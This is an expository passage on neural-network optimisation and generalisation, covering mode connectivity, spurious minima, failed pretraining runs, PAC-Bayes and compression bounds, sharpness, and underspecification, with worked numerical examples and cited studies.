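If training left networks in separate local optima, any path from one trained network to another would pass through a region of higher loss. Researchers have tested this by looking for mode connectivity, a continuous path of low loss between two independently trained networks. *Optimizer-Induced Mode Connectivity* (2026) credits Garipov and colleagues and Draxler and colleagues with first observing it. The early evidence came from three types of image classifier trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs.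 *Misalignment of Low-Loss Regions Causes Grokking* (2026) reports a similar test on networks that had learned addition modulo 97. Along the path between two of them, the loss stayed below 0.0015 and the accuracy above 99.85%, with little variation over ten repetitions.

The k-neuron example shows how spare neurons create such paths. With two neurons, (1, −2) and (−2, 1) both give zero loss, since they differ only in the order of the neurons. But every path between them passes through a loss of at least 1, because one weight must cross zero, which leaves an example without a neuron. With a third neuron, the two settings become (1, −2, 0) and (−2, 1, 0), and a path of zero loss connects them. The positive weight first moves gradually from neuron 1 to neuron 3, giving (0, −2, 1). The negative weight then moves from neuron 2 to neuron 1, giving (−2, 0, 1), and finally the positive weight moves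 from neuron 3 to neuron 2. The loss stays at zero because the positive weights always add up to 1 and the negative ones to −2.

This path has corners. A straight line from (1, −2, 0) to (−2, 1, 0) would fail because the loss is 2 at its midpoint, (−0.5, −0.5, 0). *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* (2026) measures this failure by the loss barrier, which is the highest loss on the line minus the average loss of its two ends. *Mode Connectivity Beyond Classifiers* (2026) explains that straight low-loss paths normally exist only if the two networks shared the early part of their training or someone has first aligned their neurons. In the example, swapping the first two neurons of one network makes the two networks identical. Real networks have symmetries besides the order of their neurons. After accounting for these, *Generalized Linear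 Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (Theus, Cabodi and colleagues, 2025) found straight paths with little or no barrier between independently trained image models and between independently trained GPT-2 language models.

These findings are evidence against a loss landscape full of isolated minima in which each run ends at a different loss. They do not rule out bad minima, because the tests start from networks that training has already brought to a low loss. We can't learn from them about runs that ended badly, or whether a lower region exists that none of the runs reached.

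### Traps that come from finite data

The spurious minima that persist in wider students, described in the previous section, are minima of the expected loss over all inputs. Training uses a finite sample, whose loss can have minima that the expected loss lacks.

Wang, Díaz and Jiang (2026), in *Benign population landscapes do not transfer to empirical risk minimization*, prove that the loss on a finite sample can have spurious local minima even when the expected loss has none. They study robust phase retrieval, where the task is to recover an unknown vector x* from measurements of (a·x*)² for random vectors a. This is like fitting a single neuron that squares its weighted input. The loss is the average of |(a·x)² − (a·x*)²|, which has kinks because of the absolute value. The only local minima of the expected loss are the two correct answers, x* and −x*. In the loss on n measurements, the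 probability of at least one spurious minimum stays above 0.136 as n grows, for any fixed number of dimensions from four upwards. The expected number of spurious minima also increases with n.

Wang and colleagues explain the mechanism with the function −t² + c|t|, where c is the average of n random numbers with mean zero. The expected function is −t², which has a peak at t = 0. But half the time c is positive, which creates a kink that makes zero a local minimum. With 10,000 samples, c is typically about 0.01 in size. If c = 0.01, the function rises from 0 to only 0.000025 and is back at 0 by t = 0.01, so any step longer than 0.01 escapes the minimum.

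This may be why simple methods rarely get trapped. In four dimensions, Wang and colleagues found spurious minima in more than half of the random problems they generated. Yet in 100 dimensions, a simple descent method with small random perturbations usually recovered the right answer once it had well over 400 measurements, even when it started near where the spurious minima in the proof cluster. Phase retrieval is a much simpler problem than training a deep network, and the theorem does not cover ReLU networks, although these also have kinks.

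Zimmermann and colleagues extend their result on skip connections to finite samples by ignoring such tiny traps. They consider only settings that have the lowest loss within a ball of a chosen radius. If the sample represents the expected loss accurately enough for that radius, such a setting has zero loss, under the same conditions on the teacher and the student as before.

### Hard tasks without bad minima

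Training can fail even when the loss landscape has no bad minima. A parity function outputs 1 if an odd number of certain chosen bits are 1, and 0 otherwise. Suppose a network has to discover which three of many input bits are the chosen ones. A network that uses only two of them is right half the time, because the third bit reverses the answer in half of all cases. Since finding only some of the bits does not reduce the loss, the gradient contains almost no information about which bits matter.

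Furman, Wäldchen and colleagues (2026), in *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness*, build on Kearns's theorem that no method relying on averages over the data can learn every parity function efficiently. Gradient descent on the full data is such a method, so the limit applies to ReLU networks trained this way, even though a ReLU network can express any parity function with a number of neurons proportional to the number of bits.

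Furman and colleagues studied tree tensor networks to find out whether bad minima are to blame. These are trees of maps in which each map combines the outputs of the branches below it and is linear in each output when the others are fixed. A tree with a single branch is a deep linear network, which cannot express parity, but trees with more branches can. They proved that every local minimum is global if it has minimum norm, meaning that no other setting of the weights computes the same function with a smaller sum of squared weights. If the weights have minimum norm at the start, gradient descent with infinitely small steps preserves it. Even without minimum norm, every imperfect setting has a path to a lower loss along which the loss never rises.

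The theorem applies to the squared loss over all inputs and assumes that the network can express the target exactly. Furman and colleagues show that relaxing the assumptions can reintroduce spurious minima. But a single class of networks is enough to support their point, since it contains tasks that gradient descent cannot learn efficiently even though there are no such minima.

Furman and colleagues suggest that very flat saddle points obstruct training. At one of them, the tree gives equal weight to both answers for every input. For the parity of n bits, moving a small distance r away from this point lowers the loss by at most a constant times r^(n/2+1). At an ordinary saddle point, the loss falls in proportion to r². For n = 64 and r = 0.1, these powers are 10⁻³³ and 10⁻². A downhill path exists, but gradient descent would take far too long to follow it. They prove that this point is flat,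 but not that training usually ends up near it. Parity is also a worst case, and large networks do learn many practical tasks.

### Runs that end on schedule

Developers of large models rarely train until the gradient vanishes. In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) trained language models with 14 million to 410 million parameters for 143,000 steps each. In *Through the Looking Glass*, Oskin (2026) trained his models for one pass through the data, which took 272,687 steps. In *An Empirical Study on Noisy Data and LLM Pretraining Loss Divergence*, Zhang, Garg and colleagues (2026) stopped some runs after 20,000 steps of a schedule designed for 15 trillion tokens because they lacked the computing power to continue.

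A run that ends this way may be unfinished rather than stuck. Van der Wal and colleagues compared their runs with the Chinchilla scaling law, a rule for how much data makes the best use of a given amount of computation. By this rule, a model with 410 million parameters should train on about 8.2 billion tokens, or 4,000 to 5,000 steps. Benchmark scores kept improving after that point. In the smaller models, scores later fell for a while, which van der Wal and colleagues link to the models' limited size.

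The learning-rate schedule also affects the shape of the loss curve. Van der Wal and colleagues lowered the learning rate as training went on, as did Oskin, who reduced it to a tenth of its peak. At a tenth of the peak rate, the same gradient produces a step a tenth as long, so the curve flattens even where the loss could still fall. In Bottou and Bousquet's decomposition, stopping early and stopping at a local optimum both contribute to the optimisation error, but longer training helps only with the first.

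### Language-model runs that fail

The best way to learn how often training fails is to repeat it with different random seeds. Early interest in this came from studies of fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model on a narrower task. Van der Wal and colleagues cite work from 2020 and 2021 in which slight changes to the starting conditions led to substantially different results. The problem persists in much larger models. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) found that changing the seed when fine-tuning a 35-billion-parameter model affected the results more than any change it tested to the data or method. The estimated standard deviation across seeds was 4.4 percentage points, but with only three runs, the true value could plausibly be anywhere from 2.3 to 27.7.

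Most pretraining runs, in which a model learns from scratch, reach similar results when only the random seed differs. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) reports a standard deviation of only 0.008 in the final loss of a 300-million-parameter model trained from five seeds. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) reports average benchmark scores of 54.3, 54.0 and 54.5 for three seeds of a 3-billion-parameter model. Larger models seem to end up more alike. In *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (2025), Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel observed that the predictions of large models with different seeds grow more similar late in training, but those of small models do not.

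Some runs do fail. The PolyPythias collection contains ten runs at each of five sizes, and two of the ten runs at the largest size, 410 million parameters, were the only clear outliers. In both, the loss suddenly jumped upwards and benchmark scores dropped sharply, which does not look like a search settling into a local optimum. Statistics of the weights began to deviate from those of the normal runs long before the scores did. But van der Wal and colleagues needed at least 120,000 of the 143,000 training steps to predict the final score reliably from these statistics, which is too late to save much computing time.

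Oskin found a higher failure rate when he trained eight copies of the GPT-2 small architecture, changing only the starting weights and the order of the data. Five copies reached a perplexity between 19.0 and 19.7. (Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss, so lower is better.) The other three ended at 21.6, 24.4 and 39.5, and their early layers had much less varied internal activity. Eight runs are too few for a precise failure rate. The rate may also not carry over to other training set-ups, because Oskin used batches of only 16 text sequences, compared with 1,024 in PolyPythias. Still, the five good runs prove that the three bad ones could have ended with better weights. This confirms premise 1 for a network of realistic design, but it does not show whether the failed runs had reached local optima.

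Zhang and colleagues studied divergence, in which the loss rises and stays high. They counted a run as diverged if its loss was more than 0.5 above its previous minimum for at least 600 steps in a row. They trained models with about 480 million to 5.2 billion parameters, using 20 seeds for each setting. With clean data and their standard learning rate, no run diverged at any size, though zero failures in 20 runs is compatible with a true rate of up to about 14%. When they inserted random tokens into the training text, only some seeds diverged. They show four example runs of a 1.3-billion-parameter model with 15% noise, two of which diverged.

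Adding layers made this kind of failure considerably more likely, while adding neurons to each layer had little effect. A model with 35 layers diverged in 15% of runs with only 5% noise. Zhang and colleagues used artificial noise and left out a common stabilising technique that normalises part of the attention calculation, so these rates are not estimates for commercial training runs. The results do show that the benefits of width in the theorems above do not extend to every way of making a network larger.

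### Reinforcement learning and missing exploration

Reinforcement learning trains an agent through rewards instead of correct answers. Bad local optima can arise here even when the network is large enough, because the agent's current policy (its rule for choosing actions) determines which data it sees.

Suppose an agent can go left for a reward of 1, or go right and choose again. A second right earns 10, and right followed by left earns nothing. If the agent chooses right with probability a the first time and b the second time, its expected reward is

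(1 − a) + 10ab.

The slope is 10b − 1 for a and 10a for b. If both probabilities start at 0.5, both slopes are positive and training leads to a reward of 10. If they start at a = 0.05 and b = 0.01, the slope for a is −0.9, because the agent rarely follows one right with another, so going right usually earns nothing. With small steps, a falls to zero while b has risen only to about 0.025. The agent then always goes left and earns 1. Raising a slightly would lower the reward, and changing b has no effect, so this policy is a local optimum.

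In practice, the agent has to estimate these slopes from its own attempts, which makes the problem worse. At the start, it goes right twice in only one of every 2,000 attempts, so it may settle on going left before it has seen the reward of 10. Researchers call this premature convergence. A larger network would not prevent it, since two probabilities are enough to express the best policy. The agent needs to explore more, by deliberately trying actions it currently rates as poor. Supervised learning does not have this problem in the same form, because the training set contains the same examples whatever the network outputs.

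### How far premise 1 holds

Premise 1 is true, but poor local optima are not the best-supported reason for it in large networks. When repeated pretraining runs fail, developers can see the loss jump suddenly, training diverge or internal activity collapse. Other runs end before the loss has stopped falling. Developers can often detect such failures without looking at the parameters, because a failed run has a higher loss than other runs of the same model. Detection is harder for the largest models, because developers can rarely afford to train them more than once and have to compare the single run with a forecast based on smaller models.

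Even when seeds agree closely, every run may fall short of the lowest achievable loss by the same amount. On a large parity task, for instance, all seeds would probably reach a loss no better than guessing. Nobody can measure the remaining optimisation error of a large language model, because nobody knows its lowest achievable loss. But a shortfall shared by every run still appears in the measured loss and test scores, so a developer can tell that a network performs poorly without knowing whether a better one exists. Errors on inputs unlike those in the tests are harder to discover, and a lower training loss would not necessarily remove them.

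## Generalisation from training data to new inputs

A setting that fits the training data may be wrong on new inputs (premise 2). Developers can use a test set to measure how often this happens.

### What the generalisation gap measures

A network's expected loss is its average loss over everything the data source might produce, with likely inputs counting for more. The generalisation gap is the difference between the expected loss and the training loss:

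gap(h) = L_D(h) − L_S(h)

Here h is the network, D is the source and S is the training set. Computing L_D exactly requires knowing D, so developers estimate L_D from a test set.

A network with a small generalisation gap can still make many errors. Suppose network A errs on 30% of the training examples and 31% of new ones, while network B errs on none of the training examples and 10% of new ones. B has the larger gap but makes far fewer errors on new examples. In *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale*, Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025) split the expected loss into three parts: the irreducible error that remains even with full knowledge of how the data arise, the amount by which the training loss exceeds that error, and the generalisation gap. They note that the gap is tiny compared with the other two parts in language models that train on each text only once or a few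 times. The gap is therefore rarely the main reason such a model fails on ordinary text.

A network overfits when it fits accidental features of the training examples at the expense of its performance on new inputs. A test loss that rises while the training loss keeps falling is better evidence of overfitting than a large gap between training and test performance. A large gap alone does not prove overfitting, as network B shows.

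A robust network gives the same answer when an input changes slightly, and a network can generalise perfectly without being robust. Suppose half of all inputs equal 0.5 and belong to class 0, and the rest equal 0.6 and belong to class 1. A network that outputs 1 whenever βx − 0.5β is above zero, for some positive weight β, classifies every input correctly, so its error rate and generalisation gap are both zero. But increasing an input from 0.5 by any amount, however small, changes the answer. Changing the bias from −0.5β to −0.55β moves the threshold to 0.55, so slight changes to either input no longer affect the answer. If β is tiny, the fragile and robust networks have almost identical parameters.

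*The Boundaries of Verifiable Accuracy, Robustness, and Generalisation in Deep Learning* (Bastounis, Gorban and colleagues, 2023) proves that, for a large family of specially constructed data sources, some network makes no errors on the training or test set, yet arbitrarily small changes to nearly half of the examples would flip its answers. With 10,000 examples, the probability that at least 48% are unstable in this way is above 99.9%. A robust network with the same architecture also has zero loss, and its parameters can be arbitrarily close to those of the fragile one. The theorem shows that such pairs of networks exist, but not that training often produces the fragile one.

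The generalisation gap is the difference between a network's error on its training data and its error on new data from the same source. A network trained on scans from one hospital may have a gap near zero and still fail on scans from another hospital's machine, because the gap does not measure the effect of such a distribution shift.

### What a held-out test establishes

Suppose a developer fixes a network and then draws n fresh, independent examples from the source. Let p be the network's true error rate and q its error rate on these examples. By Hoeffding's inequality,

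P(|q − p| ≥ t) ≤ 2·exp(−2nt²).

Setting the right-hand side to 0.05 gives t = √(ln 40 / 2n), which is 0.0136 for n = 10,000. If the network errs on 5% of 10,000 fresh examples, its true error rate therefore lies between about 3.6% and 6.4%, with 95% confidence. Halving the margin takes four times as many examples.

The inequality does not depend on the number of parameters or the quality of the search, so a network from a poor local optimum gets the same guarantee as one from the global optimum. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu, Alur and Kang, 2026) uses this fact to evaluate language models on labelled data from a new source. Because the models did not depend on those data, the guarantee has no term for their complexity. However, the guarantee covers only the average error, not the errors on the inputs that matter most for safety.

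Choosing among several networks on the same test set weakens the guarantee. Suppose 1,000 networks guess at random between two labels, so that each has a true error rate of 50%. On 10,000 examples, the luckiest will typically score about 48.4%, and a developer who picks it will think it slightly better than chance. To cover all k candidates at once, the developer can add up their failure probabilities, which gives

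t = √(ln(40k) / 2n).

With 10,000 examples, the margin grows from 1.4 percentage points for one network to 2.3 for a thousand and 3.0 for a million. This increase is small, but the calculation assumes the developer listed the networks before seeing any test results. If each result influences the design of the next network, the list must include every network the developer might have built if the results had been different, which can make it far longer.

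Training is an extreme case of choosing a model on the same data used to score it. A network with a million 16-bit parameters has 2^16,000,000 possible settings. With 50,000 training examples, the formula gives a margin of about 1,050 percentage points, which is useless because an error rate cannot exceed 100%. Counting the possible networks therefore gives no reason to trust the training loss, though it doesn't prove that the loss is misleading.

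### Perfect fits to random labels

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, showed that a low training loss can indeed be worthless. They took CIFAR-10, whose small photographs fall into ten classes, and replaced every training label with a random one. They then trained standard networks without changing the training settings. Here are their results without regularisation, a group of techniques meant to discourage overfitting:

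| Network | Test accuracy, true labels | Training accuracy, random labels | Test accuracy, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | 85.75% | 100% | 9.78% |
| Small AlexNet | 76.07% | 99.82% | 9.86% |
| Fully connected, three hidden layers | 52.39% | 100% | 10.48% |
| Fully connected, one hidden layer | 50.51% | 99.34% | 10.61% |

Zhang and colleagues trained networks on images with random labels. The networks fitted the training set almost perfectly but did no better than guessing on new images. Training took only slightly longer than with true labels. On ImageNet, a larger network reached 95.20% training accuracy on about a million random labels from 1,000 classes. The networks still fitted the training set when the researchers replaced the images with random pixels.

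The search succeeded in these experiments, so local optima cannot explain the errors on new images. Random labels leave nothing to learn, so no network could have done better, and the experiment does not estimate how often networks fail on real tasks. The results with true labels are more informative about this. All four networks reached a training accuracy of 100%, but their error rates on new images ranged from 14% to 49%, so a developer could not have used training accuracy to choose between them.

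*Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) explains that the experiment rules out the classical account, in which networks generalise because they can represent only relatively simple functions. A network restricted to such functions would have a high training error on random labels, and these networks did not. Regularisation cannot be the whole explanation either, because removing random cropping and weight decay, a penalty on large weights, lowered the Inception network's test accuracy only from 89.05% to 85.75%.

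### Double descent

The classical account also predicts that test error falls and then rises as a model gains parameters, because a model with too many parameters fits the noise. In some experiments the error falls again as the number of parameters grows further, which researchers call double descent. The error peaks where the model can only just fit the training set. *More Data Can Hurt for Linear Regression* (2019) credits Belkin and colleagues with introducing double descent in general form in 2018, and Opper with seeing similar behaviour in the 1990s.

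Adding weights to a linear model can reduce its error on new inputs. Suppose the right rule is y = x, and the only training example has x = 0.1 and a noisy label of 0.3. A model with one weight fits the example only if the weight is 3, so at x = 1 it outputs 3 instead of 1. If the model has 99 more inputs, each equal to 0.1 in the training example, many settings of the weights fit. Gradient descent starting from zero finds the setting with the smallest weights, which are all 0.03. When the first input is 1 and the others are 0, this model outputs 0.03. This is still wrong, but the error is about half as large because the model no longer needs one large weight to fit the noisy label.

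Double descent is now more of a historical interest than a practical danger. *On The State of Data In Computer Vision* (2021) cites evidence that the effect is strongest when some labels are wrong and weaker when developers stop training early. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) adds that the effect generally does not appear in studies of how language models improve with size.

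In *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, Wilson (2025) argues that neither double descent nor the random-label results required a new theory. His main example is a polynomial of degree 150 with a penalty on its coefficients that grows with the power of x. It can fit pure noise exactly, but if the data lie on a straight line, the penalty leads it to fit a straight line. Wilson calls a preference of this kind, which favours simple functions without ruling out complex ones, a soft inductive bias, and maintains that large neural networks have one too. He points out that theories from before the deep-learning era already cover this case, because they assess the function that training selects rather than everything the model could represent.

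Wilson argues convincingly against the claim that the old theory failed. The theory can show that a particular network is simple enough to generalise, but it does not explain why training found a simple one. Wilson himself says it is an open question why larger networks favour simple functions.

### How a generalisation bound works

A generalisation bound is a guarantee that, with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the training set,

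L_D(h) ≤ L_S(h) + ε,

where ε depends on the number of examples and usually on some measure of complexity. Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain (2026), in *Bound to Disagree*, give essentially this definition. A bound is vacuous if it guarantees nothing better than guessing.

The margin of 1,050 percentage points above came from treating all 2^16,000,000 networks alike. A compression bound gives simpler networks more weight. Before seeing the data, the researcher fixes a code that describes each network in bits, in which no description is the beginning of another. A network with a description of C bits gets the weight 2^(−C), so the weights of all the networks add up to at most 1.

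For any single network, the one-sided form of Hoeffding's inequality limits the probability that the expected error exceeds the training error by t or more to exp(−2nt²). The researcher allows each network a failure probability of δ·2^(−C) and solves for t:

t = √((C·ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2n)

These failure probabilities add up to at most δ, so with probability at least 1 − δ the bound holds for all the networks at once, including whichever one training selects.

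With 50,000 examples and δ = 0.05, the margin is 8.3 percentage points for a network that compresses to 1,000 bits and 26 points for one that needs 10,000. Describing 50,000 random labels from ten classes takes about 166,000 bits, and a network that reproduces them all must contain at least that much information. Its margin is at least 107 points, so the bound is vacuous, as it should be for random labels. A parameter count cannot distinguish the two cases, because the same network can fit true labels and random ones.

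PAC-Bayes bounds extend the idea from one network to a probability distribution Q over networks. The researcher fixes another distribution P before seeing the data, and the number of bits becomes the Kullback–Leibler divergence between Q and P, which measures how much Q differs from P. Suppose P is uniform between −1 and 1 for a given weight, and the network works equally well for any value between 0.4 and 0.5. If Q is uniform over that smaller interval, the divergence is log₂ 20, or about 4.3 bits, whereas storing one exact value might take 16. The bound applies to the average performance of networks drawn from Q.

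These bounds can be reasonably tight for image classifiers. Wilson cites a bound of 16.6% on the CIFAR-10 error of a network with millions of parameters. But the bounds usually apply to a network that researchers have compressed or trained in a special way. Bazinet and colleagues bound the original network's error by comparing it with a simpler surrogate. If the surrogate is wrong on at most 10% of inputs and the two networks disagree on at most 3%, the original is wrong on at most 13%. Researchers can estimate the disagreement from new unlabelled examples, which are easy to collect.

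### Bounds for language models

*Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (2024) applies a compression bound to LLaMA2 models whose parameters are rounded to 2 bits each. The bound counts single tokens instead of whole documents as data points, so n is 1.2 trillion. It guarantees that the next token the model rates most probable is wrong at most 47.5% of the time for the model with 7 billion parameters, and at most 58.26% for the one with 70 billion. The larger model gets the weaker guarantee because its description is ten times as long and the amount of data is the same. By the formula above, its margin is roughly 20 percentage points, compared with 6 for the smaller model.

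The guarantee covers contexts that occur in the data set, with only the next token drawn afresh, so it does not extend to new contexts. Several words can often continue a sentence equally well, so the 47.5% figure is not a failure rate in the safety sense.

Finzi and colleagues consider models whose training data grow in proportion to their parameters. In a typical case, the training loss is about 2 nats per token (a nat is about 1.44 bits), and their bound is about 1.8 nats higher. Random guessing gives about 11 nats. About 1.2 of the 1.8 nats come from the length of the model's description. The bounds are tighter for larger models, partly because rounding the parameters harms these models less. *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (2026) uses a different measure of complexity and reports bounds of 14.84 bits per token for GPT-2 Small and 13.60 for Gemma-2B,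 only modestly better than the 15.62 and 17.97 for random guessing.

The tightest guarantees are for fine-tuning. Zhu and colleagues fine-tuned an existing language model with 4 billion parameters by reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics and programming. They then transferred what it had learned to a copy in which training could adjust only 3,984 numbers. They rounded each of these to one of five values, so the whole change fits into fewer than 10,000 bits. The original model does not count towards the description length because it existed before fine-tuning. In four subject areas, the accuracy guaranteed with 95% confidence was 6 to 11 percentage points below the measured accuracy.

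The compressed models behind this result kept only 84% to 97% of the accuracy of ordinary fine-tuned ones. The proof also requires that the original model be independent of the fine-tuning examples. This assumption would be false if the pretraining data had included those examples, which outsiders can rarely check for public question sets. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that the bounds do not hold for a new data source without labelled data from it.

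All these guarantees are far too loose for most safety requirements. A margin of 6 percentage points is compatible at best with the weakest integrity level in the IET guide, which allows one failure in ten demands. Sharper inequalities exist for networks that make no training errors, but even with these, a network of only 1,000 bits would need about 70 million training examples to guarantee at most one failure in 100,000 demands, the strictest level for functions that act on demand. Where fresh labelled examples are available, a held-out test gives a tighter guarantee with less effort, though showing that failures are rare also takes a very large test. The bounds are useful mainly because they help explain why large networks generalise.

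### Flat and sharp minima

Many parameter settings may fit the training data equally well. One old proposal for identifying those that will also do well on new inputs is to look for flat minima, where the loss rises slowly in every direction. *Conjugate Learning Theory* (2026) gives the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian as a common measure of sharpness.

Intuitively, the loss on new data resembles the training loss but has its minimum in a slightly different place. If the minimum shifts by 0.1, the loss at the old setting rises by only 0.01 where the curvature is 2, but by 1 where the curvature is 200. Flatness is also related to compression. *Sharpness-Aware Hybrid Model Learning for Architecture-Agnostic Parameter Estimation* (2026) explains that parameters at a flat minimum need less precision, so their description is shorter. The 4.3-bit weight above is an example.

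Experiments gave the idea some support. Sharpness-aware minimisation is a training method that moves the parameters a short distance uphill, computes the gradient there, and applies it to the original parameters. It therefore penalises settings where the loss rises steeply nearby. *Eliminating Sharp Minima from SGD with Truncated Heavy-tailed Noise* (2021) reports that such methods improved generalisation on a range of tasks. It also cites Jiang and colleagues, who compared more than 40 measures and found that measures of sharpness best predicted generalisation.

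Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*, showed that most definitions of flatness have a basic flaw, because rescaling a network's weights can change how flat a minimum is without changing the network's outputs. Consider a network with output a·ReLU(wx), trained with squared-error loss on the single example x = 1 with target 1. The settings (w, a) = (1, 1) and (100, 0.01) give the same output for every input, because multiplying w by a positive number and dividing a by the same number cancels out. Both settings therefore have zero loss and generalise identically. But the curvature of the loss with respect to a is 2w², which rises from 2 at the first setting to 20,000 at the second, while the curvature with respect to w falls from 2 to 0.0002. Raising a by 0.01 increases the loss to 0.0001 at the first setting and to 1 at the second.

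The same rescaling works in any ReLU network, so a network that generalises well has equivalent copies that are arbitrarily sharp. High curvature alone therefore doesn't show how well a network will perform on new inputs. Defenders of flatness can answer that ordinary training rarely produces such unevenly scaled weights, and that a better measure of sharpness would be unaffected by rescaling. *Fisher-Geometric Sharpness and the Implicit Bias of SGD toward Flat Minima* (2026) proposes such a measure and reports that it tracks generalisation on two small image datasets, although the version that researchers can compute is not exactly invariant to rescaling.

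In a broader comparison, *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization* (2023) found that even sharpness measures unaffected by rescaling were poor indicators of generalisation in modern settings. The correlation was clearly positive in some restricted groups of models, such as one type of image network trained in a particular way, but disappeared when all the models were compared together.

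Wen, Li and Ma (2023), in *Sharpness Minimization Algorithms Do Not Only Minimize Sharpness To Achieve Better Generalization*, found that whether flatness leads to good generalisation in two-layer ReLU networks depends on the data and the architecture. In one case, flatness provably leads to good generalisation. In another, some of the flattest networks generalise badly and sharpness-aware training fails. In a third, such networks also exist, but sharpness-aware training still produces networks that generalise, so the method's success does not prove that flatness was the cause.

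### Which minimum training tends to choose

Training favours flat minima for at least two reasons. One is the step size, which limits how sharp a minimum gradient descent can settle at. The largest eigenvalue can be at most 2 divided by the learning rate, which is 20 for a learning rate of 0.1. In the example above, the largest eigenvalue is 4 at (1, 1) and about 20,000 at (100, 0.01), so training can settle at the first setting but not the second. Both settings compute the same function, so settling at the flatter one makes no difference to the outputs on new inputs.

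The second reason is that flat minima take up more of the parameter space, so a search is more likely to find them. Wilson cites experiments in which researchers drew parameters at random until they found a set with low training loss, and the resulting networks generalised about as well as trained ones. In other experiments, gradient descent on the full data set did nearly as well as the usual version with small random batches. These results suggest that good generalisation does not depend on the noise from small batches, which is often credited with steering training towards flat minima.

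The minima that occupy the most volume in parameter space do not necessarily generalise best. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (2025) compares networks trained on large and small data sets. The minima found with a lot of data look sharp when measured on a small data set, but they generalise better than any of the flat minima found with the small data set. On this account, the better minima still exist when the data set is small, but they occupy too little volume for training to find them.

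## Networks with equal test scores that behave differently

Two networks with the same test score can have very different error rates after a distribution shift, when the inputs in use are distributed differently from the training and test data. The networks may rely on different features of the input, and the test score does not show which ones.

### Shape and background

Suppose two networks are trained to tell boats from cars. In every training and test photograph, the boats are on water and the cars are on roads. Network A classifies by the shape of the object and network B by the background, and both score 100% on the test. After deployment, half the photographs show boats on trailers or cars on ferries. Network A still scores 100%, but network B falls to 50%.

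A network with two weights shows how chance can decide between these outcomes. Let s be 1 for a boat's shape and −1 for a car's, and let b be 1 for water and −1 for a road. The network outputs w₁s + w₂b, and the right answer is 1 for a boat and −1 for a car. In the training data b always equals s, so the squared-error loss is (w₁ + w₂ − 1)². The loss has the same slope with respect to each weight, so gradient descent adds the same amount to both, bringing their sum to 1 without changing the difference between them.

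When shape and background conflict, b = −s and the output is (w₁ − w₂)s, which has the right sign only if w₁ > w₂. A run that starts at (0.3, 0.1) ends at (0.6, 0.4) and classifies all these inputs correctly, while one that starts at (0.1, 0.3) ends at (0.4, 0.6) and gets them all wrong. Both end points are global optima, and the loss is zero everywhere on the straight line between them. The approximation, estimation and optimisation errors are also zero for both networks, because all three are measured on the original source. A better search or a larger test set from that source would therefore not help a developer choose between them.

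*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training procedure underspecified if it can return many networks that do about equally well on held-out data from the training source. The paper distinguishes this from a structural mismatch, where a network needs a misleading feature to get the best test score. One skin-lesion classifier, for example, relied on ink marks that doctors had drawn around lesions they judged cancerous. The doctors may have used information that is not in the image, so a network that ignored the marks could score worse on the test. In the boat example, a network can ignore the background without scoring worse. Retraining with different seeds can help to tell the two problems apart, because the resulting networks should share the defect under a structural mismatch but may differ under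 underspecification.

### One hundred copies of a language model

McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned Google's language model BERT 100 times on the MNLI data set to decide whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it, or does neither. The runs differed only in the starting weights of the final classification layer and the order of the training examples. On new MNLI examples, all 100 models scored between 83.6% and 84.8%. On average, two models gave the same label to 93.1% of these examples.

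McCoy and colleagues then tested the models on HANS, a diagnostic set on which certain simple rules give wrong answers. One such rule is that a sentence implies any other sentence made up of the same words. "The doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "the lawyer visited the doctor", but a model that only compares words will get this wrong. On pairs with subject and object swapped, the models' accuracy ranged from 0% to 66.2%, where guessing would score 50%.

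The models were reasonably consistent in five of the six main categories of HANS. In the sixth, where the second sentence reuses words from the first without following from it, their accuracy ranged from 5% to 55%. Even the best model was barely better than guessing in this category, so a developer could not have solved the problem by choosing the best random seed.

McCoy and colleagues suggest that the loss has many local minima that are equally attractive to training. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) cites later evidence for this from Juneja and colleagues, who found that models that did relatively well on the word-reuse pairs lay in a separate basin of the loss from those that failed. Models from both basins did equally well on the original task, so these are not the poor local optima of premise 1. A developer who looked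 only at that task would have had no reason to prefer either basin.

### Corrupted photographs and unfamiliar cameras

D'Amour and colleagues looked for the same effect in several practical applications. They trained an image classifier, ResNet-50, on ImageNet 50 times with different seeds. They also fine-tuned BiT, a larger model pretrained on the much bigger JFT-300M dataset, 30 times. They tested both models on corrupted images and on ObjectNet, which shows familiar objects in varied settings. The table gives average accuracy, with the standard deviation across seeds in brackets, in percentage points.

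| Test images | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| Standard ImageNet | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Altered contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0% (0.7) | 51.5% (0.8) |
| Altered brightness | 60.7% (0.3) | 72.3% (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

For ResNet-50, accuracy varied about 24 times as much between seeds on pixelated images as on standard ones, and the standard test score did not predict which network would do best on corrupted images. But the seed explains only a small part of the errors, because average accuracy fell by 56 points on pixelated images while seeds typically differed by 2 or 3 points. All 50 networks shared most of the drop, either because the training data lacked what they needed or because this kind of training regularly settles on similar features.

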